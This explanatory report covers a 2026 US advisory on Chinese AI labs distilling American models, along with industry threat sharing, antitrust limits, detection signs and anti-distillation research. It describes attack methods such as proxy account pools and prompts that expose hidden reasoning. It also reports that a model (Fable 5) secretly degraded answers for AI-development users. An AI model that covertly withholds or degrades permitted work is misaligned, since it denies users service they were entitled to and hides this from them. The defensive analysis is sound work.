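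The agencies' account of DeepSeek, as written, does not fit the models' public release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. The agencies say it distilled twelve American models to train them, but at most three of those were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 five weeks after R1, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

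However, DeepSeek kept both names for later versions. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August, an experimental version of V3.2 in September, and V3.2 itself in December. The next table matches each of the later American models with the first version of R1 or V3 released after it.

| American model | Released | Next version of R1 or V3 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
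| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | about 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 | 9 weeks |

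Some of these gaps are too short for DeepSeek to have collected answers, filtered them and trained on them before its next version, but it could have used the data in the version after that. This could explain why all these models are on the list, but not why the agencies date the collection between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, well after the middle of the year, and Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August, which is also late to count as mid-2025. Either DeepSeek kept collecting for longer than the agencies wrote, or the agencies combined several campaigns under one date.

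The dates also weaken the agencies' argument against the $5.6 million figure. That figure is for the original V3, so answers that DeepSeek collected in 2025 could not have reduced that model's cost. The argument holds only for what DeepSeek took in 2024 from the few listed models that existed then, and the advisory does not give separate figures for that period.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The dates would fit if the agencies meant M2.1, an updated version released in December. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on, so Moonshot would not have needed a proxy account to use it. The list also includes one Google model under two names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana.

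The accusations could still be true despite these errors, because a list that analysts compiled from intercepted files or the Chinese companies' own records could easily contain imprecise names and duplicates. But the list is the most specific evidence the public has, and readers who find mistakes in the part they can check have less reason to trust the rest.

### The replies from China

China's embassy in Washington had called the April memo's accusations "pure slander" and said that China attaches great importance to intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Within a day of the advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance, according to an Associated Press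 report in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also said that she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply the same day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of smearing it to protect a monopoly on computing power and data. It offered talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

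The two ministries took different positions. Mao credited self-reliance, which implies that Chinese developers did not need American models. The commerce ministry defended learning from other companies' models as normal and did not deny that the six companies had done so. Both could be partly right, because a developer can do a lot of original work and still train on Claude's answers.

The commerce ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The agencies had called distillation legitimate and useful, and objected to how the Chinese companies got access. The ministry's accusation would be a fair reply to a general condemnation of distillation, which the agencies had not made. American companies can distill DeepSeek's R1 without breaking any rules because DeepSeek publishes its weights under a license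 that expressly permits distillation, but a Chinese company that reaches Claude through proxy accounts breaks several.

*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry disputed neither the allegations against particular companies nor the account of how they routed their requests. Stan knew of no public rebuttal from the companies by September 10. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing while Washington was considering penalties. Moonshot was also trying to close a large funding round that summer, and a detailed denial would have invited investors to ask what K3 was trained on.

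### What a company could learn from the advisory

The advisory repeats several findings from Anthropic's February disclosure, including MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model and the skills that Moonshot sought.

Alibaba had also been named before. By July, Anthropic had accused it of running 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's September report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, a far more precise figure than the agencies' "millions" for all six companies together. The agencies added an earlier date, placing Alibaba's distillation in late 2025. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that is not among the six, of training on Claude's responses. The agencies introduced their list with the word "including," so they may have known of others.

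The American companies' disclosures in February did not mention StepFun or Z.AI. According to SecureWorld, StepFun used pools of employee accounts and software that spread sessions evenly among them. A developer that had seen unexplained traffic could now check whether it fit that pattern. SpaceXAI did not come forward in February, but the advisory identifies its Grok 4 as a target of DeepSeek and its Grok Code Fast-1 as a target of Moonshot.

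The advisory also combines information that no single developer has. OpenAI could learn from the agencies' lists that StepFun was collecting from GPT and Claude in the same months and wanted coding skills from both. If OpenAI had found only part of that campaign, it would have reason to look for the rest and to exchange information with Anthropic.

The least familiar information is about the distillers' own systems. The agencies write that some of these systems switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and test the answers they receive for signs of tampering. A developer can at least partly observe the switching from outside, but the testing happens after the answers have left its servers. The testing matters because the agencies also recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and a distiller that tests for tampering may detect and discard the altered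 answers.

This knowledge could have come from intelligence collection or from papers and code that Chinese engineers published. Reuters learned a good deal about distillation from Chinese documents, so a patient researcher could have found some of this without the government's help. For a small developer or cloud company without such a researcher, the advisory may be the first usable description of how a campaign operates. But to find the accounts involved, the company would still need indicators such as network addresses and payment details, which the agencies' attribution does not include.

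## How AI companies share information with one another

Kratsios promised in his memo to help AI companies coordinate against distillation campaigns, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun on their own. On April 6, 2026, seventeen days before the memo, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information to detect distillation attempts, citing people familiar with the matter. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Chinese state media read the report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress," according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

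### What passes through the Forum

The companies could already share information through a voluntary agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed in March 2025. It covers threats to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the members' experts and lawyers spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections.

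They wrote the agreement mainly with weapons and cyberattacks in mind. None of its three categories mentions distillation, but two are broad enough to include it. The table's middle column gives the Forum's examples, and the right column gives illustrative ones.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a distillation campaign might add |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around safeguards | a prompt that exposes a model's hidden chain of thought |
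| Threats | possible attackers, methods of attack, technical indicators | network addresses or payment patterns that proxy accounts share |
| Capabilities of concern | skills useful for weapons or hacking, model autonomy | little, unless the distiller was after one of these skills |

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, such as improving detection systems and profiling attackers. If Google learned from Anthropic which coding tasks distillers wanted most, it could use that information to look for similar traffic on Gemini, but not to plan its next product.

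In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum wrote in May that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements." It gave no figures or cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether an indicator from one company has ever helped another close a network of proxy accounts. The nearest public example is from February, when Anthropic said that industry partners had corroborated some of its attributions. It did not say whether they did so through the Forum.

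Some targets of distillation are not members of the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller developer belongs to it. In February the Forum planned a trial of sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

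### How pooled indicators expose a campaign

Sharing information can help companies detect a distillation campaign that each would miss alone. Suppose a distiller opens 900 accounts, split evenly among three providers, and each provider's software raises an alarm only when it links more than 500 accounts, for instance because they use the same payment card or block of network addresses. The software ignores smaller groups because a university or large employer can easily produce one. Each provider finds 300 linked accounts, so no alarm goes off.

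Suppose one provider sends the other two its indicators: the address block, a coded version of the card number and the times at which the accounts are active. The other two search their own records, find 300 matching accounts each and report the number. The total is 900, well over the alarm level, so all three can start investigating. No provider has to reveal a customer's name or anything a customer wrote.

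This works only if the distiller leaves the same trace at all three. If it uses a different card and network for each provider, the companies see three small groups with no apparent connection. The prompts are harder to disguise, because the distiller wants similar training data from every model. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share "hashed prompts" as well as account indicators, network origins and patterns of behavior, according to Just Security. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

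Distillers vary their requests, and changing one word of a prompt produces a completely different hash, so matching hashes would miss the reworded prompts. Companies could instead use codes that stay similar when the texts are similar, but those codes reveal more about what the user wrote.

Pooling also raises the count for honest customers. If a company has 250 employees and each has an account with all three providers, the total is 750, which would set off the alarm in the example. A high count therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove distillation. The content of the requests may not prove it either. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. For example, many researchers ask a strong model to grade another model's answers, as distillers do.

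### Why antitrust law makes companies cautious

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanges of information between competitors attract scrutiny because they can let companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. If three AI companies know one another's costs, prices and release plans, each can raise its prices with some confidence that the other two will follow. A list of suspicious network addresses would not help them do this, but records of suspicious accounts may show how much a large customer uses a model, what it pays and which products it is moving to.

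Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal in themselves. They judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, examining the facts to decide whether an arrangement harms competition more than it helps. The plaintiff must first show harm, such as higher prices. The companies can respond that the arrangement benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

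The benefit must be to competition. Just Security warns that public safety arguments do not fare well under this test. AI companies would therefore have a stronger case arguing that they need to stop fraud to keep investing in better models than arguing that they are protecting national security.

Just Security expects that exchanges of narrow security information would probably survive such a review. But lawyers have to consider each exchange on its facts, and a mistake is expensive because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Getting an answer from the government in advance often takes months, which is too slow when a campaign is already under way.

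Acting together carries more antitrust risk than sharing information. If three companies receive the same list of suspicious accounts and each decides alone which to close, they have made no agreement about whom to serve. If they agree to cut off a particular reseller, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott. The companies might also want to release new models only to trusted customers at first, since a distiller refused by one company could otherwise collect outputs from another's comparable model. Just Security notes that a court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal in itself.

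The companies seem to have stayed on the safer side of that line. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." His testimony is compatible with Bloomberg's report that the companies shared information to detect distillation attempts, but it implies that they were cooperating much less than the headline suggested.

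Antitrust law is probably not the only thing limiting cooperation. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit it, and the Forum's members had exchanged jailbreaks for a year under the same law. A company may not want competitors to know how it detects fraud or how many proxy accounts it missed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

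### What existing law protects

Cybersecurity companies had the same worry a decade earlier. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that lawyers were advising companies against sharing information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors but said this did not affect the 2014 statement.

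The statement covers technical information such as network addresses and the signatures of known attacks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that it does not adequately cover the less standardized information AI companies need to exchange, such as jailbreaks. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, points out that the statement also leaves out information that could reveal business details or affect prices. In the invented example, the providers could probably rely on the statement when they exchange the address block, but not if they also share what each account paid.

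The statement also describes only how two federal agencies see the law, so a state attorney general or a private plaintiff can still sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange indicators of a cyber threat, or help one another deal with it, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. It also protects them from other kinds of liability and exempts what they give the government from public records requests.

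Sources disagree on whether the act applies to distillation. Just Security says that it does not cover the new risks from AI. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He still wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

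One source of doubt is that the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service. AI companies could argue that false identities and jailbreaks go beyond a breach of terms, and that many distillers use business accounts rather than consumer ones. That argument is weaker against a distiller who buys ordinary subscriptions and asks a very large number of ordinary questions.

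Congress has also revived the act only for short periods since it lapsed on September 30, 2025. In February 2026, a few days after the previous extension had run out, Congress extended the act to September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In early December, the act was in force with about a week left.

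Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change among companies that already share information, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting. AI companies are new to sharing information about distillation, so it may discourage them too. Renewing the act unchanged would give them more time but would not settle whether it covers such information.

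### Requests for clearer rules

The antitrust agencies had an opportunity to answer the question before Kratsios wrote his memo. On February 23, 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed the campaigns against Claude, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn, including suggestions on information and data sharing, among other subjects. The inquiry began two months before the memo and so was not a result of it, but it gave the administration a convenient way to keep its promise.

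The Law Reform Institute, a group that drafts legislative proposals, asked the agencies for a joint statement, modeled on the one from 2014, confirming that narrow collaboration against distillation and other AI security risks does not raise antitrust concerns. Others, including the think tank RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, also asked for guidance on AI. Meserole's written testimony to a House subcommittee in June, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

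The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 4, according to Just Security, although this was the step most clearly within the administration's own power. On August 13, nearly four months after the memo, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), still described the new guidelines as something to watch for.

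Members of Congress proposed to settle the matter by law. On July 23 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, one of which is distillation. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of a model if they notify the Justice Department first. (The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act does not deal with sharing between developers.)

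Under the U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a company that relies on the information-sharing exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. A company that receives information would need internal controls that limit its use for non-security purposes. The exemption would not allow companies to exchange prices or costs, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop collaboration that would make security risks worse.

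The bill's wording could cause trouble for companies fighting distillation. It covers models distilled by a "covered nation" such as China, or by a company that such a nation owns, controls or directs. In September, the agencies said Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not claim that it directed them. Another clause covers unauthorized access "for the benefit of" such a nation and might apply to these campaigns, but the AI companies would have to persuade a court that a private laboratory's campaign qualifies.

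The other difficulty is that the bill requires an exclusive purpose. It allows other motives only if they account for an "insubstantial" part of what the companies do. AI companies want to stop distillation partly because distilled models take customers from them, so a plaintiff could argue that protecting sales was a substantial motive from the beginning.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. It also lists the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the text. People at the institute also wrote the Just Security articles, so the articles' account of how much antitrust law obstructs the companies comes from advocates for the bill, though Meserole's testimony supports that account.

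Latta had offered a similar exemption as an amendment in June. Senators also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had still not finished the bill in early November, when business groups were asking lawmakers to add the renewal of the 2015 act to it.

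### Competition and privacy

Supporters of the bill want a safe harbor, a rule that specifies in advance which conduct is lawful, mainly because it would let companies share information faster. An engineer who discovers a new jailbreak could warn a counterpart at another company the same day, without waiting for a lawyer to analyze the market. Smaller developers would gain the most, since they have less money for legal reviews and do not belong to the Forum.

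The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks the agencies can write a safe harbor narrowly enough to prevent abuse. Its safe harbor, which follows Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, would not protect agreements on price or output, restrictions unrelated to the collaboration's purpose, exchanges of sensitive information that the work does not require, or rules that shut others out without a technical or investment reason.

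The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia, however, opposed exceptions for particular industries in a joint comment to the federal agencies and asked for a review of each exchange on its facts. They argued that an exchange should not get automatic protection just because it uses aggregated data or goes through an intermediary. The Forum is an intermediary, and the account totals in the invented example are aggregated data. The signers included the attorney general of California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters.

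Their comment was about collaborations in general, but the worry also applies to distillation. If the Forum's members share a list of suspicious accounts and a startup is on it by mistake, the startup could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini in the same week. The companies that closed its accounts may also be its competitors. The startup could sue, and under the Schiff and Banks bill the companies would have to prove their good faith. But if it doesn't know about the list, it has little reason to suspect that the three decisions are connected.

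Even a fair exchange between competitors can compromise the privacy of the users whose records they share. Indicators may include network addresses, payment details and prompts. If Qian is right that most customers of transfer stations are ordinary users, many accounts in a pool of suspicious ones will belong to people who have never trained a model. FDD also sees a legal risk to the companies if fighting distillation requires them to share large amounts of user data.

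The 2015 act requires companies, before they share an indicator, to remove personal information they know is not directly related to a threat. The Schiff and Banks bill has no such requirement. Its internal controls limit how a recipient uses the information, but not how much personal data the sender includes. Congress could copy the 2015 rule into the bill without much loss, since providers can still do a lot with coded indicators and account totals.

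### Who would bring the companies together

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Members of similar centers in other industries, including health care, warn one another about cyberattacks. The AI center would let companies share information about new threats with one another and with the government. It could admit developers and cloud companies that are outside the Forum, and it would give the government a single place to send its findings.

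In February 2026, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting up the center, according to FDD, which urged the administration in April to move faster. Meserole told the subcommittee in June that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He has an interest in this view because the Forum runs one of those channels, but the center had by then gone almost a year without a date, which supports his argument.

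In September, the joint advisory asked model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which resell access to many models through a single account, to share intelligence with one another. SecureWorld found that the agencies did not name anyone to convene these companies or say what legal protection they would have. It also said that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for such sharing. That overlooks the Forum, but it is fair for the wider group the agencies had in mind.

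The Forum already includes part of that group, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop models and run the largest American cloud platforms. No aggregator is a member. An aggregator can see a single customer sending the same prompts to Claude, GPT and Gemini, but it has no way to report this under the Forum's agreement.

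## Defenses the government recommended and companies adopted

Kratsios promised in his memo that the government would work with industry on best practices against industrial-scale distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published voluntary recommendations in the same advisory that accused the six Chinese companies. The agencies asked American developers to look for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other companies.

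According to SecureWorld, the agencies also referred developers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The catalog's defenses include rate limits, access controls, and exercises in which a company attacks its own model. The agencies found four attacker practices that the catalog did not cover: evading regional and subscription limits, sending all requests through one central routing system, automatically removing information that identifies the sender, and choosing the cheapest route for each request.

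The three agencies list only themselves as authors, although Kratsios had promised guidance developed with industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with developers on voluntary standards, is not one of the three. NIST had already described model extraction, the broader practice of reconstructing a model from its answers, in a March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

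### Signs of a campaign

The agencies recommend watching for behavior that a distiller can avoid only by working more slowly or paying more. The table lists signs from the advisory, and its right column gives examples of honest customers who could show the same sign. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (SecureWorld and Paganini, 2026) describes some of these signs.

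| Sign | Why a distiller might show it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | After a fixed fee, further answers cost nothing | a programmer who leaves a coding agent running |
| Maximum use as soon as an account opens | The collecting software is already running | a business moving its product from another model |
| Shared registration or payment details | One supplier opens many accounts | a university or large employer |
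| Coordinated timing across accounts | One program distributes the prompts | a company's scheduled overnight jobs |
| Many network addresses on one account | Several developers or customers share it | a team that travels |
| Use around the clock | Software sends the prompts | an automated help desk |
| Thousands or millions of queries on one topic | Training requires many examples of a skill | a researcher running a benchmark |

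A subscription has a fixed monthly price, while customers who connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) usually pay by the amount of text. If a distiller hypothetically used a $200 monthly subscription to collect answers that would cost $3,000 through the API, ten such accounts would save it $28,000 a month. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers to save money. High usage relative to the subscription price is therefore a sign of this practice.

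Heavy use on an account's first day can be a sign of distillation. New customers usually try a few questions before building a model into their work, while a distiller whose account has just been closed needs the replacement to handle the old account's full load immediately.

Registration details and timing can link accounts that each look ordinary, as they did for DeepSeek's accounts in February. Timing is particularly useful when requests arrive through a reseller that removes names and addresses. If 300 accounts start within the same minute every day and stop together when their shared server fails, the pattern is still visible.

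A distiller can hide some of these signs, but doing so may make others stronger. To collect 1.2 million answers in 30 days with 400 accounts, for example, it must get 100 answers a day from each. If it cuts this to ten to look like an ordinary user, it needs 4,000 accounts and must disguise ten times as many registrations. Detection can therefore make a campaign harder to run even when it does not stop it.

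### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers, because campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillation campaigns. Its detector catches 95 percent of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 950 campaign accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 9 percent of its flags will be correct.

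Combining signs can help a great deal, but how much depends on whether the same honest customers tend to show both. The next table extends the invented example to combined detectors, on the assumption that a second sign also catches 95 percent of campaign accounts, including those that show the first.

| Detector | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
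| One sign | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two signs; 1% of innocent accounts with the first also show the second | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| Two signs; 20% of innocent accounts with the first also show the second | about 900 | about 2,000 | 31% |

The last row is probably closer to reality. A software company with hundreds of programmers may have heavy usage, shared payment details and activity at all hours, so these signs are not independent evidence against it. Paganini warns that employees who share enterprise accounts could set off false alarms for this reason. Repeated attempts to expose the model's hidden reasoning, for example, would be a better second sign because they have little to do with a customer's size.

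A developer can also choose a response that suits the strength of the evidence. It could reasonably ask all 10,940 flagged customers in the first row for more information about themselves. Closing their accounts would punish more than ten honest customers for every campaign account it removed. Secretly giving them worse answers would affect just as many people and give them less chance to object.

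In their summary, the agencies recommend altering responses to "suspected" distillation attempts. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the recommendation applies to "high-confidence" malicious requests. That is a stricter standard, since a flag that is right 9 percent of the time is grounds for suspicion but not for high confidence.

### How altered answers can slow a student

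Response alteration means changing a model's answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest reducing the depth of the reasoning, using a different correct line of reasoning, and varying the style.

In the earlier train example, the teacher added two hours to 9:40, then another 35 minutes to get 12:15. A shallower answer could give only 12:15. A different correct method would add three hours to get 12:40, then subtract 25 minutes. The model could also give the original steps as a list in one reply and as a short paragraph in the next.

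All of these answers give a passenger the correct time, but a student model trained on "12:15" alone isn't shown how to carry minutes into the next hour. A student that sees different methods and styles for similar questions is trained toward several different continuations, and it may need more examples to learn any of them reliably. But this effect is uncertain, since seeing two good methods could also make a student more flexible.

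Distillers filter the answers they collect, and correct ones are more likely to get through. A program can easily discard code that fails its tests, but it is less likely to catch working code with a thin explanation. Such code also does less harm to an honest customer than code with a deliberate bug.

Response alteration works less well when a distiller uses the teacher model as a grader. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillers who ask a model to explain its complete grading method, including how it identifies errors and weighs qualities. A developer can shorten that explanation. But if the distiller wants only a score from 1 to 10, there is no reasoning or style to change, and the developer can make the score less useful only by making it less accurate. An honest researcher who relies on the same scores would then draw wrong conclusions.

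The agencies want developers to keep the change secret from suspected distillers because a notice would prompt them to switch accounts. If the answers keep arriving and look normal, the distiller may spend weeks collecting and training on inferior data.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies treat AI safety researchers and outside evaluators as a separate case and want developers to tell them about changes. An evaluator who unknowingly tests a degraded model could miss a dangerous capability of the full model. But developers can only inform evaluators they know about. Someone testing a model independently may use ordinary accounts, send thousands of similar prompts and try jailbreaks, all of which resemble distillation. A register of approved evaluators would protect those on it, but not researchers who want to test a company's model without asking the company first.

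### Anthropic's experience with secret safeguards

Anthropic had tried secretly limiting a model three months before the advisory. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards that passed certain requests, including some related to distillation, to a less capable model. Anthropic told users when this happened. A separate, secret safeguard aimed at people developing advanced language models made Fable less effective at tasks such as building the systems used for a model's initial training.

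Anthropic disclosed the secret safeguard in Fable's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, but not in the launch announcement. AI researchers objected strongly. Within two days the company agreed to make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it had kept the safeguard invisible for a practical reason. People can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones, it said, could be narrower, with very few false positives. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* wrote that the visible replacement had a much higher rate of false positives.

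The essay also sets out a case for secrecy. A slightly worse answer gives an attacker much less information than a refusal. Some automated jailbreaking methods send a model many versions of a prompt and use each visible refusal to improve the next. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback to find jailbreaks that worked against Anthropic's safeguards.

But honest users lose that information too. They cannot report mistakes they do not know about, so the developer does not get the complaints that would help it correct its detector. The developer could also widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. These objections apply directly to altering responses, although the June controversy was about AI development rather than distillation.

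Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secretly degraded answers would fool a determined developer. One thought Chinese companies would recognize them within a few hours and then treat them as refusals. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen the full answers. A large distiller can get around this by sending the same hundred programming problems through a suspected account and a fresh one and comparing how many solutions pass their tests, but a small customer with only one account can't make that comparison.

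Stan criticized the agencies for advising companies to degrade service to users without proof of wrongdoing. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are being downgraded. A business that gets a poor answer can no longer be sure whether the question was hard for the model or the developer mistook the business for a distiller. Developers could compromise by altering the explanation without lowering the quality of the result, but many customers, including students and auditors, pay for the explanation.

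### Experiments on making answers harder to distill

Researchers were already developing ways to protect a model's answers from distillation before the memo. Many older defenses were designed for distillers who could see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible word. Li and colleagues point out in *DOGe* (2025) that a competitor using a normal API often receives only the finished text, so a defense has to work through the text itself. Their method aims to produce answers that remain accurate and coherent for users but mislead a student model trained on them.

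*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes a way to change how a model selects its words. A model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways. Suppose it gives one continuation a probability of 40 percent and another 35 percent. If the second would be less useful for training a student model, the method can make the model more likely to choose it. Over a long answer, these small changes can make the text worse training data. The researchers concluded that the method effectively blocks distillation, but described their work as a proof of concept.

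Any such defense has to do two things at once, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states as a pair of conditions. A trace is a model's chain of thought. In simplified form, the conditions are:

- student's accuracy after training on original traces − its accuracy after training on rewritten traces > δ
- teacher's accuracy with original traces − its accuracy with rewritten traces ≤ ε

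Here δ is the large loss the developer wants to cause in the student, and ε is the small loss it will accept in its own model, the teacher. Suppose a student scores 60 percent after training on the original traces and 40 percent after training on rewritten ones, while the teacher drops from 90 to 89 percent. If the developer had set δ at 15 points and ε at 2, the defense would succeed. If the teacher dropped to 80 percent, the defense would fail regardless of how much the student's score fell.

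The researchers estimate both losses on a test set that stands in for the questions people will ask, so the result depends on the choice of test. A defense could prevent a student from learning school mathematics but have little effect on how well it learns software engineering, the skill many of the accused companies wanted.

*DistillGuard* (2026) provides a framework for comparing defenses that modify, corrupt or restrict answers before a customer receives them. In one test, a separate model paraphrases the teacher's replies at a strength of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean more aggressive rewriting. This is meant to limit what a student can learn about the teacher by showing it the teacher's answers only in another model's wording. But rewording offers limited protection, because a faithful paraphrase of a proof still contains the proof.

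That limit would matter less if student models learned mainly from style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that a significant part of student models' gains in reasoning comes from copying the style of the teacher's reasoning. The paper therefore proposes varying the style instead of calculating which words would harm a student most. This is close to what the agencies recommended two months earlier. The researchers acknowledge that the main drawback of altering text is that it can make the conversation less natural.

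Distillers can also spread their requests over many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) starts from this problem and cites Anthropic's reports of campaigns aimed at a few valuable skills. It also discusses watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's text. A developer might make its model slightly favor certain words according to a secret rule, then check whether a competitor's model shows the same preference. A match could help prove that the competitor trained on the model's answers, but watermarks would not prevent that training, and most watermarking methods also change the model's output.

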